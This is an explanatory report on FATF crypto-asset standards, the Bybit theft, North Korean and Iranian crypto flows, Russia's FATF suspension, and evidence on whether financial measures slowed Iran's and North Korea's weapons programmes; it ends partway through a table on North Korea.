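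In October 2018 the FATF amended Recommendation 15, its standard on new technologies, to cover virtual assets and the firms that deal in them. It added an interpretive note with detailed duties in June 2019. Under the definition in FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), a virtual asset service provider is a person or company that does any of the following as a business for someone else:

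- exchanges crypto-assets for ordinary money or for other crypto-assets
- transfers them
- keeps them safe or manages them
- provides financial services for the sale of a new one.

Governments must license or register crypto firms and supervise them. The firms must identify their customers, report suspicious transactions and freeze the assets of listed parties. A government may ban the firms instead. Of the 144 governments that answered the question in a FATF survey (2026), 33 had done so wholly or in part. But a ban also needs enforcement, because people can still use foreign exchanges over the internet.

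A person who sends his own coins from his own wallet is not a service provider. He must obey an asset freeze like everyone else, but he has no duty to identify the recipient or report anything.

### How the travel rule works

Banks must send the names of payer and payee along with a wire transfer. The 2019 note extended this duty, known as the travel rule, to crypto firms. Countries may set a threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros. Below it, firms must still pass on names and wallet addresses, but they need to verify them only if a transfer seems suspicious. The EU applies the full rule even to these smaller transfers when they are between firms.

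Suppose Marta, a customer of an exchange in Madrid, sends €5,000 worth of tokens to Kenji, who has an account at an exchange in Tokyo.

1. Marta enters Kenji's name and the address where he wants the tokens. Her exchange has to find out which firm controls that address, because the address itself doesn't show it.
2. The Madrid exchange verified Marta's identity when she opened her account. It now screens Kenji's name against sanctions lists.
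3. It sends the Tokyo exchange both names and account references, plus a detail that identifies Marta, such as her home address. This message travels through a separate, secure channel, since anyone could read it on the blockchain.
4. The tokens move on the blockchain from one exchange's address to the other's.
5. The Tokyo exchange confirms that Kenji is its customer, screens Marta's name and credits his account.

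If the Japanese police later investigate Kenji, they can get Marta's name from the exchange in Tokyo without waiting for help from Spain.

Much less information is available if Kenji asks for the tokens in his own unhosted wallet.

| | Kenji's account in Tokyo | Kenji's own wallet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has verified Marta's identity? | Madrid, which passes it to Tokyo | Madrid, which keeps it |
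| Who has verified Kenji's identity? | Tokyo | Probably nobody |
| Who screens Kenji's name? | Both exchanges | Madrid, using the name Marta gave |
| Who can freeze the tokens after they arrive? | Tokyo | Only the token's issuer, if its code allows this |
| Who checks Kenji's next payment? | Tokyo | Nobody, if it goes to another unhosted wallet |

According to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), the Madrid exchange should still collect Kenji's details. But it has to get them from Marta, and there is no firm at the other end of the transfer to confirm them.

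No names are recorded when Kenji sends the tokens on to a second unhosted wallet. The ledger records two addresses and an amount, and no firm has to ask who the new owner is. Months later the tokens may reach an exchange in Dubai, deposited by a man who claims he got them by selling a car. The exchange can trace them through the ledger to Madrid, but it can't tell who held them in between.

The blockchain does not record every crypto payment. When two customers of the same exchange pay each other, the exchange usually just changes its internal books. An unlicensed exchange may not know who either customer is.

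### The theft from Bybit

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange. According to BusinessWorld's *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025), Bybit said an attacker had gained control of one of its wallets of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The FATF, which puts the loss at $1.46 billion, calls it the largest single theft of virtual assets in history.

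The FBI blamed North Korea within days. Its public notice, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), dated the theft to about 21 February and attributed it to hacking activity the bureau tracks as "TraderTraitor". The FBI also listed addresses linked to the theft and asked the crypto industry to block transactions with them, according to NK News' *US confirms North Korea behind record-breaking $1.5B crypto heist from Bybit* (2025).

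By the time of the notice, the thieves had converted some of the ether into bitcoin and other assets and spread these across thousands of addresses. The FATF later reported that more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets were involved. The thieves also used mixers, which pool many people's assets to hide who owns which, and bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another. North Korean launderers often finish by buying dollar-linked tokens and selling them for cash to brokers who ask few questions.

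Recommendation 15 could hardly have prevented the theft, because it resulted from a failure of computer security. The FATF says North Korean hackers also attack the outside suppliers that exchanges depend on, such as providers of wallet security. The FATF's rules mattered afterwards, when the thieves needed other people's services to convert what they had stolen.

Crypto firms stopped very little of the money stolen from Bybit. In June 2025 the FATF reported that only 3.8% had been recovered, which is about $55 million. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, had given almost the same figure in April for frozen funds, so some of the money the FATF counted as recovered may only have been frozen. Token operators and exchanges froze the funds. In the largest early success, the operator of a token called cmETH took back 15,000 stolen tokens worth about $43 million. Tether, which issues the most widely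 used dollar-linked token, froze less than $200,000 in the first days.

### How much North Korea and Iran move in crypto

The FATF wrote in 2025 that North Korea had made "billions of dollars" from attacks on crypto companies, but gave no total. More exact figures come from the UN Panel of Experts, the MSMT and Chainalysis, an American company that analyses blockchains.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Source and method |
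| --- | --- | --- |
| North Korean thefts, 2017–2023 | About $3 billion | UN Panel: 58 suspected cyberattacks that it investigated |
| North Korean thefts, January 2024 to September 2025 | At least $2.8 billion | MSMT: information from member governments and private firms |
| All known North Korean thefts to the end of 2025 | At least $6.75 billion | Chainalysis: thefts it attributes from blockchain and other evidence |
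| Receipts of addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, 2024 and 2025 | "Several billion dollars" | Blockchain analytics companies, cited by the FATF |

The Panel's and the MSMT's figures add up to about $5.8 billion, reasonably close to Chainalysis's total, which covers a slightly longer period. This agreement only partly confirms the figures, because governments and UN experts often rely on the same few analytics companies. Investigators attribute a theft to North Korea when the hackers reuse wallets, malicious software or laundering routes from earlier cases, and they can make mistakes. The totals also value the assets at the time of the theft, so they overstate what North Korea can spend on weapons after brokers take their fees and prices change.

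The Iranian estimate measures money received from any source, so it is not directly comparable with the theft totals. It may count the same tokens twice if one address linked to the Guards pays another, and it omits any address that the companies have not identified. Some of the money probably pays for ordinary trade, but the FATF reports that sanctioned Iranians have used crypto-assets to buy drone components and to send money for weapons to the Houthis in Yemen. The FATF's countermeasures against Iran now cover crypto firms.

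In the FATF's stablecoin report, the clearest breach of the UN asset freeze involves much smaller sums than the Bybit theft. North Korea's main arms dealer, which the UN listed under its former name KOMID, has tried since at least 2023 to use dollar-linked tokens as payment for goods that UN resolutions prohibit. The MSMT links such tokens to sales of military equipment and of copper for munitions. An arms dealer whose suppliers accept tokens can avoid the brokers, exchanges and banks that a thief must eventually use to get cash. The FATF admits that it has limited data on how often this happens.

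### Is a public ledger easier to trace than a bank account?

Defenders of crypto-assets often argue that criminals would be foolish to use them, because the ledger is public and permanent. This argument has considerable merit. An investigator tracing money through banks needs records from each one, and a foreign bank's records may take months to arrive. On a blockchain, she can watch the next transfer as it happens. The FBI was able to publish addresses within a week of the Bybit theft, and the theft totals above would be much harder to produce if North Korea robbed only banks. The FATF reports that even China, which prohibits crypto business, has a central-bank platform that maps transfers between wallets and labels those linked to sanctions or proliferation financing.

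But the Bybit thieves hid more of the money as time passed. In March 2025 Zhou said that 89% of it was traceable and 8% had "gone dark". A month later, 69% was traceable and 28% had gone dark. The frozen share rose only from 3.5% to 3.8%. Investigators could therefore trace most of the money, but almost none of it was where anyone could freeze it.

Banks are less transparent, but they can hold a payment while someone checks it. In February 2016 hackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea sent orders to move nearly $1 billion out of Bangladesh's central-bank account in New York. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York blocked most of them. About $101 million left the account, and Bangladesh got back roughly a third of that, including $20 million from Sri Lanka after a bank queried a spelling mistake. Two cases are too few for a fair comparison, but they suggest that public ledgers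 help investigators trace money, which is useful for prosecutions and sanctions lists. They also suggest that recovering the money depends on someone having the power and time to freeze it.

### Tokens that an issuer can freeze

Some crypto-assets do have such a person. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a steady price, usually one US dollar, and most have an issuing company that holds reserves. The FATF valued all stablecoins at $316 billion in October 2025. It cites Chainalysis's estimate that they made up 84% of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions identified that year. That $154 billion was only about as much as one day of stablecoin trading.

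An issuer can write controls into the token's code. The more common method is a deny-list, which lets everyone use the token except the holders of blocked addresses. It works only after somebody has identified an address as suspicious, and a thief can create a new one in seconds. An allow-list lets only approved addresses use the token. A Swiss financial company plans to issue a franc stablecoin this way, with banks or crypto firms verifying the owner of every wallet, including unhosted ones. If Marta paid Kenji in such a token, he would have to prove his identity before his wallet could receive it. But people who want privacy for innocent reasons would probably use something else.

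Sanctioned parties may respond to freezes by moving to tokens that cannot be frozen. After a series of freezes hit addresses linked to the Revolutionary Guards in mid-2025, the FATF warned that Iranians might switch to DAI, a stablecoin with no freeze function. According to the FATF, the Cambodian financial group Huione launched its own dollar-linked token, which it advertised as immune to freezing, after an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group. Huione laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. At least $37 million of this came from North Korean thefts, so North Korea was a small customer of a business built mainly on fraud. The US Treasury has used Section 311 against Huione, the same power it used against Banco Delta Asia.

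Freezing tokens still has some value when evaders can switch to others. Tether's token is popular because brokers almost everywhere accept it, and a supplier has little use for a token issued by a money launderer if he doubts he can resell it.

### Exchanges without a company

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, lets people trade and lend through programs on a blockchain, without a company holding their assets. North Korean launderers use decentralised exchanges to swap one asset for another. The FATF's rules apply to people and firms, so a program cannot be a service provider, but the people who control it can. In its July 2026 report the FATF sorts these arrangements by who controls them:

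| Who controls it? | Do the FATF's standards apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Identifiable people, even if they advertise it as decentralised | Yes |
| Somebody, but the authorities can't tell who | Yes in principle, though governments may have to treat it as unregulated |
| Nobody | No |

A supervisor can look for a controller by checking who can change the program, who holds most of the voting rights and who profits, but few have tried. Of the 142 governments that answered the FATF's questions on DeFi, 132 had not identified any arrangement on their territory that qualified as a service provider. Only four required such arrangements to be licensed or registered, and two had licensed or registered one. Some countries may have no such arrangements, but only 26 had assessed the risks, so many of the others probably haven't looked.

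Where nobody controls a DeFi program, the FATF wants regulators to focus on the businesses around it, such as stablecoin issuers, exchanges that convert tokens into money, and operators of the websites people use to reach it. It also recommends that governments require or encourage developers to build sanctions screening into the code or the website, according to PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules*. Screening on a website would stop careless users, but a skilled hacker can often bypass the website and send instructions straight to the program, so screening in the code would be harder to avoid.

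### How many countries enforce the travel rule?

In July 2026 FATF (2026) announced that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed travel-rule laws, up from 73% a year earlier, but the full update also includes less favorable figures.

| Measure | Result in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Say they have a travel-rule law | 91 of 109 |
| Of those, have taken any supervisory or enforcement action on it | 36 of 91 |
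| Fully or largely compliant with Recommendation 15 | 52 of 149 |
| Meet or mostly meet the requirement for preventive measures, including the travel rule | 43 of 149 |

The number of jurisdictions with a law rose only from 85 to 91. The percentage rose faster because fewer jurisdictions answered the question. Another 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's network did not respond to the survey, and the FATF assumes they have made no progress. The first two rows also use governments' own reports about themselves. The last two use published evaluations, some of which predate recent laws, so the true position is probably between the two sets of figures.

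Counting countries may exaggerate the problem, since jurisdictions with important crypto sectors make up about 97% of the world market. But the travel rule works only if a firm at each end of the transfer applies it. If the exchange in Tokyo were in a country without the rule, Marta's exchange might have nobody to send her details to, and it would have to refuse the transfer or make it without passing them on.

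A weakly supervised exchange can also reach customers in other countries. Some offshore exchanges advise users to disguise their location, and some open accounts at licensed exchanges while posing as ordinary customers. The licensed exchange then sees one account, even though hundreds of people it doesn't know may be trading through it. The FATF's minimum standard covers firms created or located in a country, and 39 of 114 jurisdictions with licensing rules said they also covered some foreign firms serving their residents. Governments have issued public warnings and had offshore exchanges' apps removed from app stores. They can also cut the exchanges off from local banks, which returns part of the work to the banks.

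In October 2026 the FATF's plenary agreed on a faster review of jurisdictions with important crypto sectors, with results due in June and October 2027, The Tribune reported. The FATF will offer them training and follow up more quickly on gaps. Focusing on these jurisdictions is sensible, but it is uncertain how much pressure the review will put on them. Poor marks on Recommendation 15 alone, like those on Recommendation 7, do not send a country to the FATF's review group, so a crypto centre could do badly in 2027 and still stay off the grey list.

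## Why was Russia suspended but never listed?

Russia has bought weapons from both Iran and North Korea during its war in Ukraine, yet it is on neither of the FATF's lists. The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion. It had never suspended a country before, and the suspension is still in force.

Russia has never been listed under the FATF's present system. However, it was on the FATF's older list of non-cooperative countries until 2002 and became a member in June 2003, according to Interfax's *FATF leaves Russia's status unchanged* (2025).

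### What Russia lost and what it kept

The FATF excluded Russia in stages. In June 2022 it took away Russia's leadership and advisory roles and barred it from decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership, according to Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. More restrictions followed in October. Because Russia had already lost its say on membership, it could not block its own suspension in February 2023.

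FATF (2023) based the suspension on the war. It said that Russia's actions ran counter to the FATF's core principles and grossly violated members' commitment to "international cooperation and mutual respect". It was also "deeply concerned" by reports of arms trade with countries under UN sanctions and by cyber-attacks from Russia. The statement does not mention any defect in Russia's anti-money-laundering laws.

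While suspended, Russia cannot attend FATF meetings or influence FATF policy, but it must still pay its dues and apply the FATF's standards. It kept its seat and full rights in EAG, the Eurasian regional body, and has since chaired it.

| | Suspension | Listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can face it | Members only | Any country or territory |
| Usual reason | A breach of a member's obligations | Serious defects in financial controls |
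| What the FATF asks of banks abroad | No specific measures | Anything from weighing the risk to cutting correspondent links |
| How it ends | The plenary decides to lift it | The country completes an action plan and the plenary agrees |

Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then the FATF's president, called suspension and listing "independent processes" when a reporter asked her about Russia, according to O'Donoghue (2025), in *FATF explains why it has not blacklisted Russia*. South Africa's case shows how separate they are. On the day it suspended Russia, the FATF put South Africa on the grey list because assessors had found weak controls there. South Africa remained a full member throughout and left the list in October 2025.

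TASS's *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* reports that Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's financial intelligence agency, said the suspension placed no obligations or restrictions on financial institutions in Russia or abroad. The agency was right, which is why Ukraine wanted more. The FATF did ask all countries to watch for attempts to evade sanctions, but a bank in Dubai or Mumbai could keep serving its Russian customers as before.

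### Ukraine's case for listing

Ukraine, which is not a FATF member, first asked the FATF to list Russia in April 2022, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024), which cites a document that Politico obtained. Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that Russia had been nominated 14 times, always at Ukraine's request (ПРАЙМ, *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году*, 2026). The FATF has held 14 plenaries since April 2022, so her figure would mean one attempt at each.

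In *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia*, released before the October 2023 plenary, Ukraine's Ministry of Finance cited President Vladimir Putin's admission that the Russian state had fully financed the Wagner mercenary group, at a cost of about $1 billion. It also accused Russia of trading arms with Iran and North Korea in breach of UN sanctions, and of letting terrorists and criminals use its crypto exchanges.

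Ukraine placed more emphasis on Russia's ties to North Korea and Iran in 2024, after Russia and North Korea signed a partnership treaty that June. Ukraine's finance ministry said that North Korea was supplying missiles and troops in exchange for oil, and that Russia was buying Iranian ballistic missiles and building closer banking ties with Iran. The ministry argued that Russia was giving both countries "a back door" into the international financial system (The Kyiv Independent, *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia*, 2024). Ukraine's dossier also covered the laundering of money from stolen Ukrainian grain and minerals.

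Tom Keatinge, who directs RUSI's centre for finance and security, told the newspaper that a listing would force banks and regulators in indifferent countries to take notice of Russian transactions. That is reasonable, given the evidence that listed countries receive fewer payments. But Russia was already under heavy American and European sanctions, and the banks still serving it had accepted the risk of sanctions. A FATF listing would have mattered most in countries that reject Western sanctions but accept the FATF's standards, and several of those countries had a say in the decision.

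### North Korean accounts in Russia

FATF (2024) came closest to endorsing Ukraine's argument on 23 February 2024, when it noted with concern the "growing financial connectivity of Russia with countries subject to FATF countermeasures". Only Iran and North Korea were then subject to countermeasures. The FATF also mentioned risks of proliferation financing, but it named no banks and gave no amounts.

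In September 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a group of banks and companies in Russia and in South Ossetia, a Georgian region under Russian occupation. It said that MRB Bank in South Ossetia had secretly opened accounts for two North Korean banks, the Foreign Trade Bank and Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation. According to the Treasury, couriers delivered millions of dollars and roubles in cash for these accounts, and some of the money paid for Russian fuel. Earlier that year, intelligence officials from US-allied countries had told the New York Times that Russia had released $9 million of about $30 million in frozen North Korean funds.

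Both North Korean banks are on the UN list. If the Treasury is right, the accounts breached the UN ban on correspondent relationships as well as the asset freeze, and any release of frozen funds would need to fall under a UN exemption. But the accusations come from governments that support Ukraine, and outsiders can't check the intelligence behind them. The known sums are also small compared with what North Korean workers in China and Russia earn. It is unknown how much of those wages passes through Russian banks and how much travels as cash.

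### Who opposed a listing

The FATF does not publish members' positions, so outsiders learn of them from leaks. After the October 2024 plenary, three sources told Reuters that countries including China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had rejected Ukraine's proposal, and two of the sources added Brazil (Comsure's *Russia FATF's 'blacklisting' rejected by China, India and others* (2024)). One source said instead that the FATF had postponed the proposal to gather more evidence. Two years later Russia is still unlisted, so whether the proposal was rejected or postponed has made little practical difference.

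Russia had lobbied hard. In May 2023 Bloomberg reported, from documents and from officials in NATO countries, that Russia was threatening to upend defence and energy deals with India and others unless they helped to block further measures (The Japan Times (2023)). A Russian state agency told its Indian counterparts that five areas of cooperation were at risk, according to The Wire (2023):

- the oil company Rosneft's work with the Indian refiner Nayara Energy
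- arms exports and technical cooperation on defence
- new joint aviation projects
- the Kudankulam nuclear power plant
- a cargo agreement between Russian and Indian rail companies for a north–south trade corridor.

Neither government responded to Bloomberg's questions. Ukraine's finance ministry made similar allegations about China and Saudi Arabia, and said Russia was also pressing African governments to accept it as an observer in their regional body.

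The threats may not have changed anybody's position. India had abstained on UN resolutions about the invasion and had large commercial interests in Russia, so it might have opposed a listing anyway. But the threats suggest that Russia expected a listing to hurt, whatever its officials said about the suspension.

### Russia's marks

Opponents of listing also had a reasonable argument, because countries normally enter the listing process through poor evaluation results and Russia's were fairly good. The table compares Russia's results with the FATF's current thresholds for referral, using the FATF's *Russian Federation* and *The Russian Federation's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019).

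| Threshold for referral | Russia in 2019 | Russia after its 2024 follow-up report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 or more of 40 Recommendations partially compliant or non-compliant | 5 | 3 |
| Such marks on 3 or more of the six core Recommendations | 1 | 0 |
| Low effectiveness on 6 or more of 11 outcomes | 0 | Not re-rated |
| Low or moderate on 9 or more outcomes, at least 2 of them low | 5 moderate, 0 low | Not re-rated |

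Russia did less well on proliferation financing. In 2019 it was rated only partially compliant with Recommendation 7 and moderately effective on Immediate Outcome 11. According to FATF's *Russian Federation's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024), the 2024 follow-up raised the Recommendation 7 rating to largely compliant but lowered the rating on new technologies, including crypto-assets, to partially compliant.

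There are reasons to treat these results with caution. Basel Institute on Governance's *Russia's money laundering risks* calculated an average effectiveness score of 58% for 2019 and warned against taking such numbers at face value. The effectiveness ratings were based on a visit three years before the invasion. EAG carried out the follow-up because Russia was suspended, and the experts came from China, India and Uzbekistan, according to EAG's *On publication of the follow-up report of the Russian Federation* (2024). Two of those governments reportedly opposed a listing later that year. However, the FATF's network reviewed the report before publication. A country can also have good laws on freezing assets while its government ignores them.

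EAG announced Russia's higher rating on proliferation sanctions on 29 February 2024, only six days after the FATF had expressed concern about Russia's financial links with countries under countermeasures. Both could be right, because the follow-up examined Russia's legislation up to July 2023, while the FATF's statement concerned Russia's actions.

### Would a listing have been political?

The French economist Jacques Sapir told TASS that listing Russia would discredit the FATF and cause it to collapse. The prediction of collapse is probably exaggerated, but the worry behind it is serious. China and India pass the FATF's calls on Iran and North Korea to their own banks. If they came to see the lists as a way to punish Western governments' enemies, they might apply those calls less carefully.

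Some supporters of listing Russia lent weight to the objection that a listing would in effect be a sanction. Timothy Ash, an emerging-markets strategist, argued in The Kyiv Independent that a blacklisting could serve as a bargaining chip in peace negotiations. Such a listing could have ended with a peace deal, whatever the state of Russia's financial controls.

This objection is strong against listing Russia for the invasion, but much weaker against a review of its dealings with North Korean banks. A country can be nominated for review over a proliferation-financing threat even if its ratings are good, and in 2009 the FATF considered more than the quality of Iran's laws when it called for countermeasures against the country. Evidence of accounts held for UN-listed banks would be a better ground for reviewing Russia than the war. An action plan could require the Russian authorities to find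 and freeze those accounts, though the government might not agree to it.

### Consensus and the veto

Russia can protect itself in the Security Council with its veto, which it used in 2024 to end the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea. It has no vote in the FATF, but the consensus rule there has still protected it.

| | Security Council | FATF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes needed | Nine of fifteen, with no veto from a permanent member | Consensus of the member delegations |
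| Who can block a measure | Any one of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | In practice, three or four delegations together |
| Can the accused country block it? | Yes, if it is a permanent member | Not alone, and not at all if it is under suspension |
| Legal effect of a decision | Can bind every UN member | Depends on national law |

The FATF's rule spreads the power to block more widely. Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa have no veto in the Council, but together with India they could stop a FATF listing without China's help. The United States and its allies can use the same rule to keep Russia suspended. Neither side can change Russia's status without the other, so it has not changed since February 2023. China and India evidently did not block the suspension, perhaps because it cost their own banks nothing.

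Ties to powerful countries do not always keep a country off the lists. The FATF grey-listed both Turkey, a NATO member, and South Africa, which belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies alongside Russia and China. Both had already received poor evaluations, which made it harder to call the decisions political. But no permanent member of the Security Council has been on either of the current lists. Good evaluations are part of the reason, and the record does not show what the FATF would do if one of the five did badly.

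### The European Union's own list

In December 2025 the European Commission added Russia to the EU's separate list of high-risk countries, after opposition from BRICS members had prevented a FATF listing, according to Ukrinform's *EU to blacklist Russia for money laundering*. The decision took effect in January 2026 and requires banks in the EU, but not elsewhere, to check business involving Russia more closely.

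The Commission cited defects in Russia's controls rather than the war. The Russian-language broadcaster RTVI reported that these concerned Rosfinmonitoring's independence and ability to cooperate with foreign counterparts, the transparency of company ownership, and crypto-assets. Of these areas, only crypto-assets also received a poor rating from the FATF's network, which rates Russia fully compliant on its financial intelligence unit and largely compliant on company ownership. Rosfinmonitoring called the decision politicised and complained that the EU had prepared it without Russian participation. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, weakened the Commission's case by welcoming the listing as a way to push Russia into real negotiations.

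### Russia's status in late 2026

The FATF has issued no separate statement on Russia since February 2024. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel partly blames Ukraine's own financial monitoring service for the fading attention. ПРАЙМ reported that the October 2026 plenary did not change Russia's status.

Polyakova says Russia is preparing for an evaluation in 2028 and takes it very seriously because trade with friendly countries depends on it. Under the schedule in EAG's *General information*, Russia submits its technical information in August 2028, assessors visit in March 2029, and the plenary approves the report that November. Assessors will have to consider how Russia handles North Korean money under the stricter version of Outcome 11. Even if the ratings were bad enough for a referral, the usual one-year observation period would delay any listing until at least late 2030.

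## Did financial measures slow the Iranian and North Korean weapons programmes?

Financial measures can hold back a weapons programme by raising its costs, delaying its technical progress, or leading the government to change its policy. One can happen without the others. Suppose a sanctioned buyer has to pay $150,000 for a vacuum pump that used to cost $100,000. If the pump arrives on time, the measures have raised costs but delayed nothing. If it arrives a year late while the engineers are still stuck on another problem, the programme has still lost no time. A government may also put up with higher costs and delays without changing its policy.

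There is fairly good evidence that the measures raised costs, but little evidence that they delayed the weapons programmes. Iran changed its policy for a few years, and North Korea at most paused.

### Iran's centrifuges before the 2015 agreement

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that explodes in a bomb. Centrifuges spin a uranium gas to raise that share to about 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, counted the centrifuges and weighed the enriched uranium at Iran's main enrichment plant, Natanz.

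These figures measure Iran's ability to make bomb fuel, not its work on the bomb itself. US intelligence agencies believe Iran gave up a coordinated weapons programme in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*. That was three years before the first UN financial sanctions.

The centrifuge counts below and the first and last weights come from Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. The other weights come from IAEA (2010), IAEA (2011), PBS (2012) and IAEA (2013).

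| Date | Centrifuges enriching at Natanz | Low-enriched gas produced to date | Main measures since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2009 | 3,936 | 1,010 kg | UN asset freezes from December 2006 |
| November 2009 | 3,936 | 1,808 kg | FATF countermeasures |
| Late 2010 | 4,816 | 3,135 kg | Tighter UN, US and EU sanctions on banks |
| February 2012 | 8,808 | 5,451 kg | EU freeze on the central bank's assets |
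| February 2013 | About 8,990 | 8,271 kg | SWIFT cut-off; EU oil embargo |
| Autumn 2015 | About 9,000 | 16,142 kg | Limited relief from January 2014 |

The clearest interruption to Iran's nuclear programme came from sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium there fell from 4,920 in June 2009 to 3,772 in January 2010. Critical Threats (2016), a project of the American Enterprise Institute, estimated from data up to 2012 that Stuxnet delayed the plant's expansion by about a year. It found no visible effect from sanctions. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing even during the sabotage.

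### The SWIFT cut-off of 2012

On 17 March 2012 SWIFT, a Belgian company that has to obey EU law, disconnected the Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. These banks could still send payment instructions by telephone or fax, or through another bank. But this was slower and more prone to error and fraud, which gave foreign banks another reason to refuse. Iranian traders relied more on exchange houses, gold and barter, all of which cost more than a bank transfer.

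Enrichment did not slow down. Natanz produced about 150 kg of low-enriched uranium gas a month in the 16 months before February 2012 and about 230 kg a month over the next year, a period that fell almost entirely after the cut-off.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Iran had already bought or made the machines. It had started up 2,600 more centrifuges between November 2011 and February 2012, according to Arms Control Association's *February 2012 IAEA Report on Iran* (2012). The number it installed afterwards is a better test. Natanz had 9,156 centrifuges in February 2012, counting idle ones, and 16,424 in August 2013. Iran may have been using up stockpiled parts, but 17 months after the cut-off it had evidently not run out.

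A delay is more plausible for Iran's more advanced centrifuges. The IR-1 produced about 0.8 separative work units a year (the standard measure of enrichment effort), while the second-generation IR-2m should produce about five. Early in 2012 Iran was filling its underground plant at Fordow with IR-1s, although it had planned to use advanced models there. The Arms Control Association's *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013) reported that Iran began installing IR-2ms in the main plant at Natanz only in early 2013, after years of testing. By August it had 1,008 of them, with an expected output equal to that of about 6,300 IR-1s.

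Advanced centrifuges need carbon fibre and special steel, which are subject to export controls. If Iran had trouble getting them, customs officers may have contributed as much to that as banks did. Some of the delay in Iran's programme was probably due to ordinary engineering trouble, and nobody has shown how much was due to financial measures.

### Why did Iran accept limits?

The IAEA's figures changed sharply only after Iran signed an interim agreement in November 2013. Three months later, IAEA (2014) reported that Iran had installed no additional centrifuges at its enrichment plants. Under the full agreement of 2015, Iran dismantled thousands of centrifuges and shipped tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The Wisconsin Project's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* estimates that before the agreement Iran could have made the fuel for one weapon in as little as a few months, and that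 afterwards it would have needed about a year.

Financial pressure probably helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran traded centrifuges for relief from sanctions, including renewed access to SWIFT, and Hassan Rouhani had won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to end the country's isolation. But the United States also made a large concession by accepting that Iran could enrich some uranium at home. Pressure achieved much less without an acceptable offer. After 2018, American sanctions were at least as severe, but no comparable agreement followed.

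The FATF's countermeasures were not much use as a bargaining chip, because American and European negotiators could promise to lift only their own sanctions.

### Enrichment after the United States left the deal

The table below gives the weight of the uranium alone, which makes up only about two-thirds of the gas, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier table. The 2020 figure comes from the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, the 2021 figure from Punja's *IAEA estimates Iran's enriched uranium stockpile despite challenges*, and the 2025 figure from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Iran increased stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium before Israeli attack* (2025).

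| Date | Enriched uranium | Highest enrichment | Financial pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 to mid-2019 | About 200 kg at most, under the deal | 3.67% | Low at first; severe US sanctions from November 2018 |
| February 2020 | 1,021 kg | 4.5% | Severe US sanctions; full FATF countermeasures return |
| May 2021 | 3,241 kg | 60% | The same |
| June 2025 | 9,875 kg | 60% | The same |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | UN sanctions restored; FATF names four countermeasures |

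Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew almost tenfold in just over five years of full American sanctions and full FATF countermeasures. During that time, its Natanz site was sabotaged at least twice, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60% within days of the second attack, in April 2021.

In February 2020 Iran already had the machines, uranium and trained staff to enrich more, so a lack of money had not held it back and cutting off foreign payments could do little to stop it. It had about 12,000 IR-1 and 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges in storage, which it had not yet reinstalled even though it had announced in January that it would no longer observe any limit on their number.

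Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes little extra work. Robert Goldston, a Princeton professor quoted in The Week's *What we know about Iran's uranium stockpile* (2026), said that Iran had done 99% of the centrifuge work needed to bring its 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium to weapons grade. Once enriched to that level, the stockpile would be enough for about nine bombs.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, three months before the UN sanctions returned, and began attacking the country again in February 2026. The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Any slowdown since then is therefore almost no evidence of whether snapback or the FATF's newest countermeasures worked.

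Andrea Stricker and Mark Dubowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that opposed the 2015 deal, argue in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the strikes set Iran back more than diplomacy ever did, at least temporarily. They also say Iran is no longer enriching. They are right that bombs destroyed more equipment, but under the deal inspectors knew where Iran's uranium was. In November 2026 inspectors still could not verify the location of the 440.9 kg (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). In June the IAEA could not say whether Iran had stopped enriching (JNS, *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*). It had also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making after June 2022, and says it cannot repair that gap (IAEA 2025).

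### North Korea's tests and warheads

| Period | Main measures | Nuclear tests | Missiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005–2010 | Banco Delta Asia; first UN asset freezes | October 2006, May 2009 | Long-range launches fail |
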